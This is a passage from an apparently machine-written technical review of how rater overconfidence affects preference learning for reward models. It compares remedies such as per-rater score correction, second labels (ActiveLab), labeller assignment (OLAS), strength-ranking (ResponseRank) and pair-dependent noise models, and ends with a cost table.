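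Most of that gain is irrelevant to comparisons. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, but an offset cancels out when one person scores both answers. Adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. A correction with a positive slope can't change which answer scores higher, so the model predicted 68.3% of choices correctly with or without it. The correction did improve the predicted probabilities, lowering the average loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, but this improvement came from a minority of raters, and the loss on a typical pair barely changed. On MultiPref, whose labels are ordered categories instead of scores, the method reduced the error by only 0.5%.

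The corrected scores had a larger effect when used as new training labels. Relabelling the pairs and retraining raised accuracy on new users' choices by 8.8 percentage points for one language model, in a single run, and by 12.9 points for another, averaged over seven runs. The method compares raters with the reward model, not with the truth, so it can correct exaggerated scores but not confident mistakes. It also pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, which may erase real differences in the preferences of under-represented groups.

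### A second rater or a new question

A learner that underestimates rater error also underestimates how informative a second label on the same pair is relative to the first. In the earlier example with a true error rate of 25% and an assumed rate of 5%, the first label provides 0.19 bits, and a second from an independent rater provides 0.14, about three quarters as much. The learner calculates 0.71 bits for the first label but only 0.17 for the second, less than a quarter as much, so it will move on to new pairs too readily.

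Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, present a rule that scores labelled and unlabelled items together and sends out those with the lowest scores. The score of an item is a weighted average of several probabilities that its current label is right:

- the classifier's probability for the label,
- for each rater who has labelled the item, a probability based on how often raters agree with each other,
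- the probability that a random guess would be right, which matters less as the item collects more labels.

For example, suppose there are two classes, all the weights are equal, and raters agree 80% of the time. If the classifier is 70% sure about an item that nobody has labelled, the score is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.60. If one rater has labelled the item and agrees with the classifier, the score is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67, so the unlabelled item goes first. If the rater disagrees, the classifier gives the rater's label a probability of only 30%, and the score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53, so that item goes to a second rater before anyone labels the unlabelled item.

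The weights are based on how often each rater agrees with others on the same items, so expressing confidence doesn't increase a rater's weight. The method also addresses overconfidence in the classifier by using temperature scaling in every round to better match its probabilities to the raters' labels. This is needed because a classifier that chooses its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. The same step also improved several other selection methods.

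Goh and Mueller varied the error rate of simulated raters who labelled a robot's sensor readings with the direction it should take. Allowing second labels never made the classifier less accurate than spending the whole budget on new items, and it helped more as raters became less reliable. They consider second labels vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. The runs without second labels also used a different selection score, so the difference may not come only from relabelling. In a separate test on images labelled by real people, their method beat the common alternatives. All these tasks have a correct class, however, whereas two raters who disagree about a preference may both be right.

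Having every rater label every item is a poor use of labels. Ahadi and colleagues compared eight methods on the music clips, and the one that sent each selected clip to the whole crowd and took the majority vote finished last. It covered far fewer clips for the same number of labels, and its F1 score was 0.58, compared with 0.65 for choosing both clips and workers at random.

Ahadi and colleagues' own method, OLAS, collects only one label per item and is designed to get that label right. It assumes that errors are less likely when the labeller is more accurate and more likely when the classifier is more uncertain. They prove that, under this assumption, giving the most uncertain items to the most accurate labellers minimises the worst error rate in a batch. OLAS also excludes any assignment whose predicted error is above a limit.

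This advice seems to contradict the teacher-selection result only because the two methods have different goals. OLAS is meant to find the correct class for each item, so a more accurate labeller always helps. But when the better answer is already known and the goal is to estimate how much better it is, a labeller's errors can be useful.

In simulations on five standard datasets, OLAS scored highest on four under one formula for labeller error and on all five under another. The design favoured OLAS because the simulation produced a wrong label whenever the formula gave an error of 0.2 or more, and OLAS used the same formula to refuse assignments above 0.2. It therefore received almost no wrong labels. The researchers acknowledge that the two limits are the same.

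The music test is more demanding because the method had to estimate the error formula from people's labels, although the same formula also filled in answers the workers never gave. OLAS scored 0.682 there, slightly below the 0.690 of uncertainty sampling with the same way of assigning workers. This assignment method raised the score by two to three points whether the clips came from uncertainty sampling or random selection. With random workers, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on the music clips, 0.671 to 0.650, whereas random selection had done better on four of the five simulated datasets under the first error formula.

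The main danger with overconfident raters is misestimating their accuracy. Ahadi and colleagues warn that if an estimate is wrong, the resulting mistakes enter the training data because there is no second label to expose them. Suppose one rater reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another reports 75% and is right 80% of the time. A designer who ranks them by confidence will send the hardest pairs to the less accurate rater. The error can also persist, because a rater with a low early estimate gets few hard items that could show the estimate is wrong.

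### Using strength only as an ordering

Soft labels turn ratings such as "much better" into numbers, and those numbers are too high when the rater is overconfident. *ResponseRank* uses only how a rater's labels rank against each other. It groups comparisons by rater, ranks each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. It also puts an artificial item with a reward gap of zero at the end of each ranking, so that the model learns to give the preferred answer the higher reward.

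For a group of two comparisons, with fitted gaps s₁ for the stronger preference and s₂ for the weaker, the probability of the ranking is

P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

If the fitted gap is 2 for the rater's stronger preference and 0.5 for the weaker one, the loss is 0.78. Swapping the gaps raises the loss to 1.93. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases, because it does not depend on preference strength. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

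Exaggeration does no harm as long as the order of the ratings is right. A rater who calls everything "much better" produces only ties, so the learner can use the choices alone. With soft labels, the same rater would inflate every reward gap.

The closest test of using the order of preference strengths rather than their size is a simulation in which response times indicated preference strength and some raters were faster than others. Ranking each rater's comparisons by response time matched the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. Converting response times directly into reward gaps did worse than the Bradley–Terry model because it ignored the differences in speed. The direct method would be reasonable if all raters were equally fast and the designer knew the exact relation between time and preference. Soft labels have the same weakness if they assign "much better" the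 same fixed probability for every rater.

The results for people's own strength labels are less encouraging. On MultiPref, ranking by stated strength improved the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 test by only 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Agreement between people was a better guide to strength. Ranking by how far four raters agreed on each pair improved the score by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. However, four labels per pair would cost much more than this saves if a designer had to buy them for the purpose.

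### Letting the error rate depend on the pair

In the spatial model of Nadagouda and colleagues, described earlier, people are unreliable when two items are either nearly identical or very different. If the items are at distances d₁ and d₂ from the user, the chance of choosing the first is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d₂² − d₁²) / (σ√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴))))

where σ is the noise parameter. Because the fraction can never exceed 1/σ, the formula also sets a minimum error rate. At σ = 0.3 the assumed error never falls below 3%, and at σ = 0.1 the minimum is 0.005%. If a designer trusts confident raters and sets σ too low, the learner will treat answers on the best-spaced pairs as almost infallible.

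A one-dimensional example shows the effect on question choice. Suppose the user is equally likely to be at +1 or −1, and σ is 0.3. Two items at +1 and −1 give an EIG of 0.78 bits. Items at +0.1 and −0.1 are too similar, and items at +10 and −10 are too different, so each of those pairs gives 0.14 bits. A model with constant noise that also gives 0.78 bits for the first pair would give a full bit for the widest pair, and so would ask about that pair.

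Their selection method, Info-Synth, constructs the best question directly instead of scoring every pair in a pool. It centres the two items on its current estimate of the user, so that the outcome is as uncertain as possible. It then separates them in the direction where the estimate is least certain, by a moderate distance given by the formula. If raters can judge only existing items, it looks for a similar pair in the dataset.

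On synthetic data, Info-Synth located the user more accurately than an earlier method when σ was 0.1, and about equally well when σ was 0.001. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier method was not designed for their error formula. In a test on the Reddit summaries, with one randomly chosen rater, a version that selects from existing pairs predicted choices about as well as scoring the whole pool did, and took much less time. A third test tuned a simulated robot. These results suggest that the method is fast and, if its assumptions hold, chooses questions well, but they don't show that people err as the formula describes.

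In the paper's "confidence aware" model, "confidence" means the assumed reliability of a rater's choice. Raters don't report how confident they are. A rater who confidently prefers a fluent but wrong answer still gets a low assumed error rate if the two answers are a moderate distance apart. To correct for this, designers would have to use pairs with known correct choices to measure how errors vary with the features of a pair. The logistic regression of Ahadi and colleagues is a simple version of this.

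### What the remedies cost and where they act

Suppose a project has 50 raters and a budget of 10,000 labels. The label counts below are illustrative and assume 100 test comparisons per rater for recalibration, 20 for a fitted β, and second labels on a tenth of the budget.

| Remedy | Extra labels | Acts on | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate stated confidence | 5,000 | Choosing and updating | Selected pairs unlike the test pairs |
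| Fit β for each rater and choose whom to ask | 1,000 | Choosing and updating | Consistent biases |
| Adjust each rater's scores, as in *PEBS* | 250 scores | Updating, if the scores become training labels | Confident mistakes |
| Ask for second labels, as in *ActiveLab* | 1,000 | Choosing and updating | Mistakes that raters share |
| Use only the order of strength | None if already recorded | Updating | Strongest preferences on the wrong pairs |
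| Let error depend on the pair | None for an assumed formula | Choosing and updating | A formula of the wrong shape |

Recalibration takes many judgments here because it treats each rater separately. Pooling the raters would require fewer judgments, but would correct everyone for the group's average overconfidence instead of their own. All raters can judge the same 100 test comparisons, so the designer needs to write them only once.

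Some of the methods from earlier sections need no extra labels. Raising the assumed noise mainly improves updating from answers, and R-IDeA improves the choice of questions. Treating β as unknown, as psi-marginal can treat the slope, affects both the updating and the choice of questions. Letting raters decline to answer helps only if they decline on the pairs they find hard, and overconfident raters may not.

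In the earlier example with deceptive and plain pairs, correcting only how the learner updates would recover about 60% of the lost information, while correcting only how it chooses pairs would recover almost all of it. To correct the choice, the designer has to find out which kind of pair the learner overrates.

A cheap first check is to have a second rater label the pairs the learner ranks highest. At the disagreement rates calculated earlier, two independent raters would disagree on about 14 of 30 deceptive pairs, while the learner predicts about 5. But if the same fluent mistakes mislead both raters, they will agree, and only comparisons with known answers can reveal the problem.
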